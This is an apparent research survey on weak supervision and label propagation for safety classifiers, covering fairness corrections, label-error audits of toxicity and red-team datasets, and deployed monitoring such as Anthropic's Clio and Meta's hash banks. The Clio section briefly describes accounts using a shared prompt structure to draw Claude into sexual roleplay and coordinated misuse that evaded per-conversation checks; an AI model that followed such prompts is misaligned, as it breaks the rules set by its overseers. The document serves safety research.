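*Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) studies labeling functions that work well for one group and badly for another. In one example, a bank uses a credit score threshold to label loan applications. The threshold may be accurate for people born in the country but not for immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history.

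In their model, each function has a center, which is the point in the data where it is most accurate. Its accuracy at a distance *d* from the center is

1 / (1 + exp(−2*θ*/(1 + *d*)))

where *θ* measures how good the function is at its best. A function that is right 95 percent of the time at its center is right 81 percent of the time at a distance of 1 and 57 percent at a distance of 9. Shin and colleagues prove that if a group's examples lie farther and farther from the center on average, the function's accuracy for that group falls toward 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. This can happen even if the true labels would allow a perfectly fair classifier.

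They also found this pattern in census data used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One function was right 90 to 100 percent of the time in one group and only 60 to 70 percent in the other, whose members lay farther from its center. In the model, unlike in the three-function example, accuracy never drops below chance. But a function that marks every prompt without threatening words as harmless, for instance, can do much worse than chance on a narrow slice of prompts.

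Their correction first estimates each function's accuracy within each group from the agreement among the functions. If a function is clearly worse in one group, the method matches each example in that group to a similar one in the other group and copies the function's vote on the match. Two versions of the method first use optimal transport to shift the whole group so that its distribution lines up with the other group's. The label model then combines the corrected votes as usual.

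One test used CivilComments, a collection of about 400,000 online comments, of which roughly 10 percent are toxic. Shin and colleagues wrote seven functions, each of which marks a comment as toxic if it contains a word from that function's list. The list for race included "black", "white" and "african" as well as "racist" and "nazi", so the function marked ordinary comments about Black people as toxic. The researchers compared comments annotated as being about Black people with all others. Their main measure of fairness was the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups in the share of comments that the classifier marks as toxic.

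They repeated the test on HateXplain, a collection of about 17,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, grouping the posts by whether race was a target. The word lists did little better than guessing on these posts, so they added five existing toxicity classifiers as labeling functions.

| Dataset and training labels | Accuracy | F1 | Demographic parity gap | Toxic comments found per 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
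| CivilComments, true labels | 0.893 | 0.251 | 0.083 | 18 |
| CivilComments, weak supervision | 0.854 | 0.223 | 0.560 | 21 |
| CivilComments, corrected | 0.882 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 3 |
| HateXplain, true labels | 0.698 | 0.755 | 0.238 | 465 |
| HateXplain, weak supervision | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.170 | 299 |
| HateXplain, corrected | 0.612 | 0.687 | 0.072 | 426 |

The corrected rows use the version of the method that reduced the gap most. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the accuracy (*A*) and F1 score (*F*). The share of all comments that the classifier correctly labels toxic is *F*(1 − *A*)/(2(1 − *F*)).

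On CivilComments, the correction improved accuracy and almost closed the gap, but recall on toxic comments fell from about 21 percent to 3 percent. Of roughly 13,400 toxic comments in the test set, the classifier found about 2,800 before the correction and 390 after it. Accuracy rose anyway because false alarms dropped from about 9,000 to 2,800. A classifier that marked nothing as toxic would have been about 90 percent accurate, higher than any of the three classifiers. Shin and colleagues attribute the lower F1 score to the small share of toxic comments.

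The smaller gap is also misleading. According to the true labels, 31.5 percent of the comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 10.6 percent of the others, so a perfect classifier would have had a gap of 0.21. The corrected classifier's gap was close to zero because it marked hardly anything as toxic in either group. The reported difference in recall between the groups fell from 0.546 to 0.026 for the same reason, with recall at only about 3 percent.

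Training on the original labels was not a better choice. The resulting classifier caught slightly more toxic comments than one trained on true labels, but it also raised thousands of false alarms, probably mostly on comments about Black people. Even the classifier trained on true labels caught only about 18 percent of the toxic comments, so part of the problem was the model, a simple logistic regression on text embeddings.

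On HateXplain, where toxic posts are common, the same correction found 42 percent more of them and narrowed the gap. But the combined labels were less accurate, at 0.584, than any of the five added classifiers alone, which scored between 0.625 and 0.649. The word lists may have lowered the combined accuracy, since they were right on only 41 to 45 percent of posts and rarely voted toxic, which would have made them agree with each other.

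These tests used groups that were already annotated. For data without groups, Shin and colleagues look for slices where a function often disagrees with the combined label. On a mushroom dataset, correcting these slices raised F1 from 0.866 to 0.935. Disagreement would be a weaker guide in the three-function example, because the functions are usually wrong together. Spying requests make up 3.7 percent of the prompts on which the three functions disagree, compared with 2 percent of all prompts.

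### Letting accuracy vary by region

Chen and colleagues' method, Liger, uses k-means to divide the embeddings into parts and estimates each labeling function's accuracy separately in each part, rather than assuming one accuracy for the whole dataset. If a function abstains on an example but has voted on a neighbor within a set distance, Liger extends that vote to the example.

This depends on the smoothness assumption, which here covers votes and abstentions as well as labels. For labels, the condition is

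|Pr(*y* = 1 | *x*) − Pr(*y* = 1 | *x*′)| ≤ *K* · *ρ*(*x*, *x*′)

where *ρ* is the distance between the embeddings of two examples and *K* is a constant. The smaller *K* is, the smoother the data. If the embeddings of the harmless "my phone" prompt and the harmful "her phone" prompt are 0.02 apart, *K* must be at least 50. One part of the error in their bound grows in proportion to *K* and to the width of the parts, so it would be large here unless the parts were tiny. Smaller parts have fewer examples in them, however, and another part of the error grows with the number of parts.

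On six text and video tasks, Liger scored an average of 14.1 points higher than an ordinary label model. Most of the gain came from extending votes, which added 13.1 points alone. Local accuracies added 3.8 points alone, but only about one point when the votes had already been extended. The best settings used between one and seven parts, so a typical part held a large share of the dataset. A slice that makes up 2 percent of the data would usually be a small minority in parts that large, and would barely affect the estimated accuracies.

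In the three-function example, even a part containing all the spying requests and nothing else wouldn't solve the problem. Within that part, each function is right 10 percent of the time, and the three agree exactly as often as three functions that are right 90 percent of the time. Liger's analysis assumes that every function beats chance in every part, so Liger would estimate their accuracy at 90 percent and keep the wrong labels.

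Liger also requires the share of each class in every part. If a team knew that a part was entirely harmful, it could label that part without any labeling functions. But cluster-level labeling itself tries to learn this share from seeds. The two methods could therefore work together, with people judging a random sample from each part to find out where the functions fail. The sample would still need to be large enough to reveal a rare harm.

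The choice of embedding affects how smooth the data are. In the task about married couples, a sentence can mention several pairs of people, and without further information each pair gets the same embedding even if only one pair is married. Chen and colleagues appended a question to each sentence asking whether the two people being classified were spouses. The embeddings became smoother and F1 rose from 48.5 to 52.2 percent. Like the question-based embeddings of Peng and colleagues, this method works only if someone thinks of the right question first.

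### Whether a few correct labels would do better

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers have greatly overestimated the benefits of weak supervision. Most of the methods it examines use some correctly labeled examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without those examples, none of the methods clearly improved on the weak labels themselves. A language model trained directly on correctly labeled examples needed only about ten per class to beat a leading weak supervision method on most classification tasks.

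Finding ten examples per class takes little labeling only if every class is common. If a harm occurs in one of every thousand prompts, finding ten examples means labeling about 10,000 random prompts. For unbalanced datasets, Zhu and colleagues drew the same total number of examples at random instead of a fixed number per class. With two classes and ten examples for each, that would be 20 random prompts, and 98 percent of such samples would contain no example of the harm.

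They also tested training the model on weak labels first and then on correct ones. This worked best when about half of the correct labels contradicted the weak ones, and much less well when more than 70 percent agreed. In the earlier dataset of 100 clusters, 98.8 percent of the cluster labels are right, so in a random sample, only about one in 85 correct labels would contradict the cluster label. A team correcting the classifier this way would have to search for prompts with wrong labels.

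Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that the earlier result came from easy datasets with few classes of similar size. They built a benchmark called BoxWRENCH from harder tasks and measured the crossover point for each, which is the number of correct labels at which training on those labels alone does as well as training that also uses weak labels. The crossover point was below 200 on four of six older datasets, but above 1,000 for sorting Amazon reviews into 31 product categories and for sorting questions to a bank into 77 types.

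Better labeling functions can raise the crossover point. On a task about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues refined the keywords and made some functions consider the distance between the two names in the text. The crossover point, measured by F1, rose from about 800 labels to 1,600. Functions can also work on new data. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English, reused English functions on them, and still reached crossover points above 1,000.

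The most relevant task for rare harms is Claude9, which uses sentences from online terms of service. More than 90 percent of the sentences are acceptable, and the rest contain one of eight kinds of unfair term. A law graduate student wrote the labeling functions. Even with 200 correct labels, the largest number available, training on correct labels alone performed worse than weak supervision.

| Correct labels | Accuracy with weak labels | Accuracy without | Macro-F1 with weak labels | Macro-F1 without |
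|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.149 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.351 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.914 | 0.911 | 0.493 | 0.256 |
| 200 | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.558 | 0.349 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the nine classes, so each rare class counts as much as the common one. With 200 correct labels, the weak labels made almost no difference to accuracy but raised macro-F1 by 21 points. If the F1 score for acceptable sentences was about 0.95 in both cases, the eight unfair types averaged around 0.51 with weak labels and 0.27 without.

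This is good evidence that weak supervision can help with rare classes. It helped here because an expert had written labeling functions for those classes, which is possible only when someone already knows about them. The correct labels also mattered, since with only 12 of them, macro-F1 was barely above the roughly 0.11 that a classifier would get by calling every sentence acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues don't report recall for individual classes. An average F1 of 0.51 across the eight unfair types could mean that the classifier handled all of them moderately well, or that it never found one of them and averaged 0.58 on the other seven.

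The choice of label model made a large difference on this task. In a related comparison, a majority vote among the functions gave a macro-F1 of 0.582, and Snorkel gave 0.557. FlyingSquid, which estimates accuracies with the three-function formula, gave 0.352, almost the same as using no weak labels, so it lost nearly all the benefit of the expert's work. Estimating the accuracy of each function did not improve on counting votes on Claude9.

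### Language models as labeling functions

Language models can write the functions in place of an expert, but the resulting labels can be much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a set of labeled examples and asked it to write keyword functions for the same tasks. On Claude9, its functions covered 91 percent of sentences, but only 15 percent of the resulting labels were correct, compared with 91 percent for the law student's functions. Because more than 90 percent of the sentences are acceptable, the model's functions must have marked most acceptable sentences as unfair. The gap was smaller on the bank questions, at 62 percent against 81 percent.

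GPT-4o also did poorly when it classified a sample of the Claude9 sentences directly. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better at both tasks. The comparison also measures only the labels' overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the rare unfair terms the model's functions caught.

A language model can also act as a labeling function by voting on each example itself. A team might put the same question to one model in three wordings and count each wording as a separate function. But if the model misreads a kind of disguised request, it will probably do so in all three wordings. Thapaliya and colleagues found such shared errors within clusters of similar papers. A label model that assumed independent errors would treat agreement among the three answers as evidence that they were right. Different models would give more independent votes, as long as they hadn't learned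 the same errors from similar training data.

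## Audits of existing datasets

In an audit, people or a strong model re-examine the labels of a finished dataset. Audits of medical images have shown that one broad label can hide a subtype that a model often misses, or a subtype whose labels are often wrong. Auditors of safety datasets have disputed about 2 to 20 percent of labels, depending on the data and the auditor. None of these audits directly counted the harmful examples that cluster propagation mislabeled in a safety dataset. The closest work is a study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. It reports 2.5 million propagated labels but no test of their accuracy.

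### Hidden stratification

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" to describe data with unrecognized subsets of cases that may affect model training, model performance and patient outcomes. The uncommon, aggressive type of lung cancer in Tosh and Hsu's example could be one such subset.

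"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" takes its main example from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors usually treat by inserting a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewing a well-known model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found drains in 80 percent of them. The model's overall AUC of 0.87 hid the difference between cases with a drain, where it was 0.94, and cases without one, where it was 0.77. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

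Reading through a model's errors in this way, called error auditing, can reveal a subset nobody had thought of, but a reviewer may miss a pattern that occurs only a few times. In schema completion, an expert instead lists the subsets in advance and labels the test data by subset, so the method can't find a subset the expert leaves off the list. Schema completion showed that a model for hip fractures found 98.1 percent of all fractures but only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones.

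The remaining approach, algorithmic measurement, uses clustering to look for subsets with high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the model's internal features for the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 17 percent of cases in a high-error cluster and 84 percent in a low-error cluster, which would have strongly suggested to a reviewer that the errors were related to drains. On bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subsets. Across their tests, they report performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets.

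### Correct labels and wrong labels

A model can fail on a rare subset even if every training label is correct. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2022) gives two reasons. Some subsets are hard because they resemble another class. Others are too small to have much effect on the average error, which training minimizes. In one example, each of two classes contains a rare subset that makes up a share *α* of that class. As *α* shrinks, an ordinary linear classifier's accuracy on the rare subsets falls toward zero in proportion to *α*. A classifier trained to minimize error on the subset where it does worst approaches 100 percent accuracy on the rare subsets.

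George is a method for improving a model's performance on its worst subset when nobody knows the subsets. It trains a model, clusters the examples within each class by the model's internal features, and trains a new model to do well on its worst cluster. On four image tasks, it reduced the error rate on the worst subset by an average of 22 percent, compared with 51 percent when the same training used the true subsets. K-means often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so the researchers made more clusters than they expected to need.

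All of this assumes correct labels, but some of the bone and joint X-rays were mislabeled. They were labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist reviewed them and found that 92 percent of the fractures were labeled "abnormal", but only 60 percent of the degenerative joint disease cases were. Degenerative disease was more common than fractures, so rarity doesn't explain the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists tend to leave out findings of little clinical importance.

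Cluster-level labeling also produces wrong labels concentrated in certain subsets, and George could make their effect worse. If all the spying requests are labeled "harmless", George searches only within the harmless class for subsets that contain them. They might form a cluster with a high error rate there because the first model classifies many of them as harmful. The second round of training would then push the new model to classify them as harmless.

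### Estimating label errors from neighbors

The largest audit of safety labels, *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), relies on the same assumption as cluster-level labeling, that an example and its nearest neighbors in the embedding all have the same true label. Disagreement among neighbors must then come from labeling errors. Zhu, Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of human checks, because ten judgments per comment on all seven Civil Comments labels had cost about two million dollars.

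An example and its two nearest neighbors provide three labels for what should be one true answer, much as three labeling functions would. Let *p* be the true share of harmful examples, *a* the chance that a harmful example is labeled harmful, and *b* the chance that a harmless one is. If errors are independent and don't depend on the text, then

Pr(an example is labeled harmful) = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

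Pr(it and one neighbor are) = *pa*² + (1 − *p*)*b*²

Pr(it and both neighbors are) = *pa*³ + (1 − *p*)*b*³

The researchers count how often each pattern occurs and solve for the three unknowns to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong. To decide which labels are wrong, they give each example a score that rises with the share of its neighbors that have the same label. They then flag the lowest-scoring examples, up to the estimated number of errors, and switch their labels.

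| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments, about two million online comments with seven labels | 2.2% to 5.7%, depending on the label |
| SafeRLHF, questions and answers with safety labels | 4.5% |
| BeaverTails, also questions and answers | 7.0% |
| Anthropic Red-Team, attempts to make a chatbot misbehave | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless, pairs of conversations ranked by harmfulness | 15.1% |

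The average over all 11 sets of labels is 6.16 percent. These are the algorithm's estimates, and people checked only samples of them.

The two highest rates partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data. In the Harmless set, they split each pair and labeled the less harmful conversation harmless, even though both might be harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the method flagged only 5.4 percent. In the Red-Team set, they split each conversation into single exchanges and gave every exchange the conversation's label. These are propagated labels, with the conversation as the group. One flagged exchange had inherited the label "harmful", although in it a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The paper gives no error rate for whole conversations, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the splitting.

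### Whether the check mistakes rare harms for errors

The check could remove correct labels from a rare harm, because such examples have mostly harmless neighbors. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, 1,800 harmful prompts are in two threat clusters and 980 spying requests are scattered among everyday prompts. If every label is correct and a prompt's nearest neighbors are like random members of its cluster, the three equations give *p* = 2 percent, *a* = 90 percent and *b* = 1 percent. These values imply that 980 of the harmful labels and 200 of the harmless ones are wrong.

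The lowest-scoring harmful labels would nearly all belong to spying requests, and the lowest-scoring harmless labels to the 200 harmless prompts in the threat clusters. Switching these labels would turn a perfectly labeled dataset into almost exactly the one that majority labels produce, with recall near zero on spying requests. If the team started with the majority labels instead, neighbors within each cluster would always agree, and the method would estimate that there were no errors. Real neighbors are closer to each other than random members of a cluster are, so the result would be better if spying requests lay near each other.

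Zhu and colleagues provide some direct evidence from Civil Comments. They had people recheck 1,000 comments whose toxicity labels the method had flagged.

| Proposed change | People judged the comment toxic | People judged it not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| From not toxic to toxic (903 comments) | 342 | 561 |
| From toxic to not toxic (97 comments) | 24 | 73 |

Of the 97 toxic labels that the method would have removed, 24 were correct, so it does sometimes mistake true harms for errors. The sample is small, though, and the paper doesn't report whether those 24 comments were of unusual kinds. The method also found 342 toxic comments that had been labeled harmless, about 14 for each toxic comment it would have mislabeled. A team that used it only to choose comments for people to read would gain a lot from it.

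Switching labels automatically is harder to justify, because human reviewers agreed with only 415 of the 1,000 proposed changes. The reviewers also found 189 errors among 1,000 comments that the method had not flagged. Zhu and colleagues calculate from these figures that the method detects 69 percent of errors (415 of 604). But it flagged less than 5 percent of all comments, so unflagged comments in the sample should count about 20 times as much as flagged ones. With that weighting, about 20 percent of the toxicity labels were wrong and the method caught only a tenth of the errors.

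In a smaller, more favorable check, a person who also read ChatGPT's explanations judged 200 comments and found that cleaning had raised label accuracy from 91.0 to 95.3 percent. If cleaning had succeeded only as often as in the larger check, it would have lowered accuracy by almost a percentage point. Judgments of toxicity vary, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two checks.

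Classifiers trained on the cleaned labels did better on the comments that people had rechecked. For one language model, F1 on toxicity rose from 47.3 to 53.9 percent. The paper also reports gains on a "consensus" test set, which contains only comments whose original and cleaned labels agree. That set leaves out any harmful comments that the method relabeled as harmless, so scores on it can't measure the damage from those errors.

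There is also reason to suspect that unusual examples are mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image test sets, cites earlier work showing that images every model gets wrong are more likely than others to be mislabeled or impossible to classify.

### Keyword labels in Protect

Labels based on keywords tend to mark harmless text as harmful, the opposite of the error that majority labels make in mostly harmless clusters. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a content filter that their company, FutureAGI, trained mainly on publicly available safety datasets. In samples of the data, they found many labels that seemed to depend on certain words instead of the meaning of the whole text. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reconsider every label, and checked samples of its proposed changes themselves.

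Gemini's labels differed from the original ones on 20.9 percent of 48,218 texts. It changed 9,738 labels from harmful to harmless (97 percent of the changes) and 341 from harmless to harmful. If the published class sizes are those after relabeling, it changed about 32 percent of the harmful labels and 2 percent of the harmless ones.

The small number of newly found harms is only weak evidence that the original labels missed few. Gemini might have missed the same disguised requests that the keywords did. The paper doesn't report how accurate Gemini's changes were or break them down by type of harm, so some of the 9,738 could be correct labels on an unusual type of harm.

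Avinash and colleagues were more careful with images. They kept every original harmful label to avoid losing unsafe content, and rejected Gemini's 2,104 proposed changes from harmful to harmless. They allowed changes from harmless to harmful, and Gemini proposed 1,353 of those.

The researchers also used a speech program to turn the texts into about 48,000 audio clips with varied accents and emotions, and gave each clip the label of its text. But they argue elsewhere in the paper that tone of voice can be vital for judging safety. If so, a harmless sentence spoken in a threatening voice may have needed a different label.

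### The Moltbook labels

In the much larger Moltbook study, Zerhoudi and colleagues used 20 centers for each toxicity level to propagate labels from 44,376 annotated posts to about 2.5 million posts and comments. They write that two human experts annotated the original posts and that GPT-5.1 validated the result.

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced those annotations, gives a different account. It reports that two people labeled a random sample of 381 posts, and that GPT-5.2 labeled the full set after matching the human labels on 91.9 percent of the sample. If this is right, there are about 6,500 propagated labels for each post that a person read, instead of 56. The sample would also have contained only about five malicious posts, so the 91.9 percent agreement is very weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 recognized them.

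Zerhoudi and colleagues report no accuracy test for the propagated labels. They could have held back some of the annotated posts and checked how often the nearest center gave the right level. The published figures still allow some indirect comparisons.

| Toxicity level | Share of annotated posts | Share after propagation | Comments at the same level as their post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73.0% | 39.2% | 61.0% |
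| Edgy | 8.4% | 33.3% | 59.2% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.1% | 29.8% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 17.3% | 38.9% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 7.2% | 19.9% |

The malicious share grew fivefold. Some of that growth may be real, because the annotated posts end on January 31, while the larger collection includes comments and runs until March 9. But the method also favors rare levels, because it uses one center for every 32 malicious posts and one for every 1,620 safe posts, and the nearest-center rule doesn't account for how rare a level is.

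The labels on political posts suggest that this caused errors. Jiang and colleagues found that 39.7 percent of the annotated political posts were safe, but after propagation only 0.22 percent of political posts and comments were labeled safe. The annotated set had about 250 safe political posts, less than 1 percent of all safe posts, so they probably had no cluster center of their own, and the nearest center would often belong to another level. If so, a rare harmless type was labeled as something worse, which is the reverse of labeling a rare harmful type as harmless.

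The last column of the table compares each comment's level with that of the post it replies to. The figures are low for toxic and malicious comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such comments depend more on the commenter than on the post. However, both labels are propagated, so an error in either can make a matching pair look different.

Comments at rare levels also match their posts less often by chance. If posts have roughly the same mix of levels as the whole collection, a toxic comment placed at random would match its post about 3 percent of the time, and a safe comment about 39 percent. The observed rate is therefore almost ten times the chance rate for toxic comments, compared with 1.6 times for safe comments. By this measure, toxic comments are more strongly associated with their posts than safe ones.

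The figures are evidence against using whole threads as clusters. If a team gave every comment the level of its post, four out of five comments labeled malicious in the study would get a different level.

Errors in these labels may also come in large blocks. The account with the most harmful content had 22,447 items marked toxic, manipulative or malicious, and its comments were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.93. Near-copies almost always have the same nearest cluster center, so a mistake on one would be repeated on thousands. A person could check such a block by reading a few of its comments.

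### Other audits of safety data

More recent audits mostly use language models to find suspicious labels, and their results depend on which model does the judging. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the test data of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of response pairs in which people marked the better response. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human label wrong in 31.5 percent of the pairs that an automatic method had flagged, and in 18.4 percent of randomly chosen pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in total, but when two other models judged the same pairs, all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

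*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit of the same collection, linked its quality problems to differences in models' safety behavior between demographic groups. An overall error rate would not reveal these differences.

Harmful content labeled safe also turns up when a model applies a written policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a filter in which language models debate whether a response breaks the rules. The filter flagged a response that explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, which had been labeled safe in the original dataset. Its developers present such cases as examples and looked for them where the filter and the labels disagreed. This method would therefore miss a harmful response labeled safe if the filter also classified it as safe.

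*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabeled 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets under one list of 15 categories, using several language models and people to settle disputes. A shared list lets researchers compare error rates by type of harm, which a single "unsafe" label does not.

However, labels for types of harm can be much less reliable than the overall verdict. For *ATBench* (2026), a collection of recorded AI agent sessions, five reviewers checked every session after automatic filtering. They changed the verdict of safe or unsafe in only five sessions, but among the unsafe sessions they made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. If a team used such labels uncorrected to measure recall for each type of harm, it could credit a detector with finding one type when the examples belonged to another.

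## Deployed systems that judge or act on groups of similar content

Some companies group similar content in the systems that monitor their own products, where a wrong judgment affects users directly. Anthropic's Clio and Meta's Media Matching Service banks are two examples with detailed public records. Clio clusters conversations with the chatbot Claude so that staff can spot patterns of misuse, but it doesn't give a conversation the label of its cluster. Meta's banks do apply one judgment to many items, because software can remove every copy of an image once reviewers decide that it breaks the rules. In 2022, Meta left a harmless cartoon in a bank even though 210 users had won appeals against its removal. Harmful content that a system wrongly lets through usually leads to no appeals, so that mistake is harder to notice.

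### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary that answers a set question, such as what task the user wants done. It leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model turns the summaries into embeddings, and k-means sorts them into clusters, often thousands of them.
3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
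4. Claude and k-means arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top.
5. Staff browse the clusters on a map, which they can color by other facts, such as how often Claude refused.

The question asked in the first step affects which conversations are grouped together, as in the question-based embeddings of Peng and colleagues. If the summary of a spying request mentions that the partner doesn't know, the request may be placed farther from ordinary phone questions than it would be based on its original wording.

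Clio summarizes each conversation individually and doesn't propagate labels. When staff want safety scores, a model reads and scores each conversation. The clusters reduce only how much people have to read. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the individual summaries.

One of Tamkin and colleagues' tests of Clio resembled cluster-level labeling, although the labels were topics. Claude generated 19,476 conversations on known topics, Clio clustered them, and each cluster was then assigned to one of 20 broad categories. The category was correct for 94 percent of the conversations. In a second set of 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful topics, it was correct for 84 percent. Tamkin and colleagues think the lower accuracy comes partly from Claude's evasiveness about harmful material and partly from overlap between the categories.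 Because the harmful conversations were in a separate set, the test couldn't measure how often one would be hidden in a mostly harmless cluster.

The researchers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments by hand and found that about 3 percent of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. But they were checking whether conversations matched the cluster's topic, so a request to read a partner's messages would probably count as a correct member of a cluster about phone settings.

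### Comparing clusters with classifier flags

To look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers for harmful conversations, Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for concern. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so concern scores account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. A cluster with high concern and few flags may contain harm that the classifiers miss, while one with low concern and many flags may contain false alarms.

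The researchers found several kinds of false alarm this way, including résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. They also found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

This comparison treated the concern scores as correct. Their rank correlation with human scores was 0.84 on 200 conversations. However, Anthropic's tools had already flagged half of those conversations, and a model and a person agree on a ranking more easily when the sample contains many clear cases.

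Averages can also hide a rare harm. If 1 percent of a cluster scores 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.04. The published plot omits clusters with an average below 1.75 to stay readable, so it could leave out a cluster in which 18 percent of conversations have the maximum score. Staff could still search the individual scores for high ones in clusters with low averages. A project that labels only a few seeds per cluster can't do this because it has no individual scores for the rest of the cluster.

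The classifiers flagged 31 percent of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes, and 60 percent in a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content. If a team labeled each cluster by majority vote of these flags, the whole roleplay cluster would be labeled harmless and the whole novel cluster harmful. The number of wrong labels would depend on how many conversations actually broke Anthropic's rules, which the flag rates don't measure.

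| What is true of both clusters | Wrong labels per 100 roleplay conversations | Wrong labels per 100 novel conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The flags are all correct | 31 | 40 |
| Every conversation breaks the rules | 100 | 0 |
| No conversation breaks the rules | 0 | 100 |

Tamkin and colleagues list both clusters as possible failures to flag harm because the clusters' concern scores were high, so the first row probably understates the harm in them. One label per cluster would contradict many of the classifiers' results, but the rates don't establish that the clusters were mixed. A classifier that caught a random 31 percent of uniformly harmful conversations would produce the same rate as a perfect classifier on a cluster that was 31 percent harmful. Only reading individual conversations would distinguish these cases. Even where the classifiers missed harm in a conversation, Claude may have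 refused to give a harmful answer.

### Abuse that is visible only in groups

Labeling conversations one by one can also miss coordinated abuse. In one large cluster, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, so "harmless" would have been the right label for each, but staff found that the accounts were working together, which the rules forbid. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexual roleplay. Tamkin and colleagues report that simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts.

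The clusters only prompted an investigation. Authorized staff looked into the accounts before removing them. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone, because innocent users could be in the same cluster.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then clustered only those. Filtering first makes a rare misuse a larger share of the clustered data, but the clusters leave out anything the filter misses. Most of the election-related activity that staff removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's policy prohibits.

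Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that k-means can group rare topics poorly, that a broad cluster title can obscure an important subtopic, and that Clio can't prove the absence of a behavior. They call Clio "not useful" for finding rare but consequential cases, such as a single example of extreme misuse. If a cluster of 1,000 phone questions included ten spying requests, a title based on a sample would probably be only about phones.

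Anthropic continued to use Clio after publishing the paper. Its report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes investigations that combined Clio with classifiers and hierarchical summarization, a related method. One of the operations investigated used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts that promoted clients' political views. Anthropic describes the investigations as a way to catch harms that its standard detection misses, but it credits the techniques jointly, so the contribution of clustering alone is unclear. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists several other ways of finding misuse, including tips from partners and public sources.

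### Media Matching Service banks

Meta's banks go further than Clio because the system can remove a matching post without anyone looking at it. When a reviewer finds an image that breaks a rule, software converts the image into a hash, stores the hash in a bank for that rule, and compares it with other images on Facebook and Instagram, sometimes including old ones. Depending on the bank, the system may delete a match or put a warning screen over it. Some banks instead hold acceptable images that the system should leave alone. The reviewer's decision works like a single seed label that the system propagates to every match.

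The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, thinks Meta probably uses perceptual hashing, which can match an image even after someone rotates it or adds a watermark. Images grouped this way are much more alike than the prompts in a cluster. But even identical images can need different labels, because a picture of a terrorist attack may be propaganda in one post and news reporting in another. The Center therefore recommends automatic removal only for the worst material, which breaks the rules in every context.

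### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a bank meant for content related to criminal organizations. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ruled on the case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta told the Board that a reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image enters this kind of bank, but the rule didn't prevent the error.

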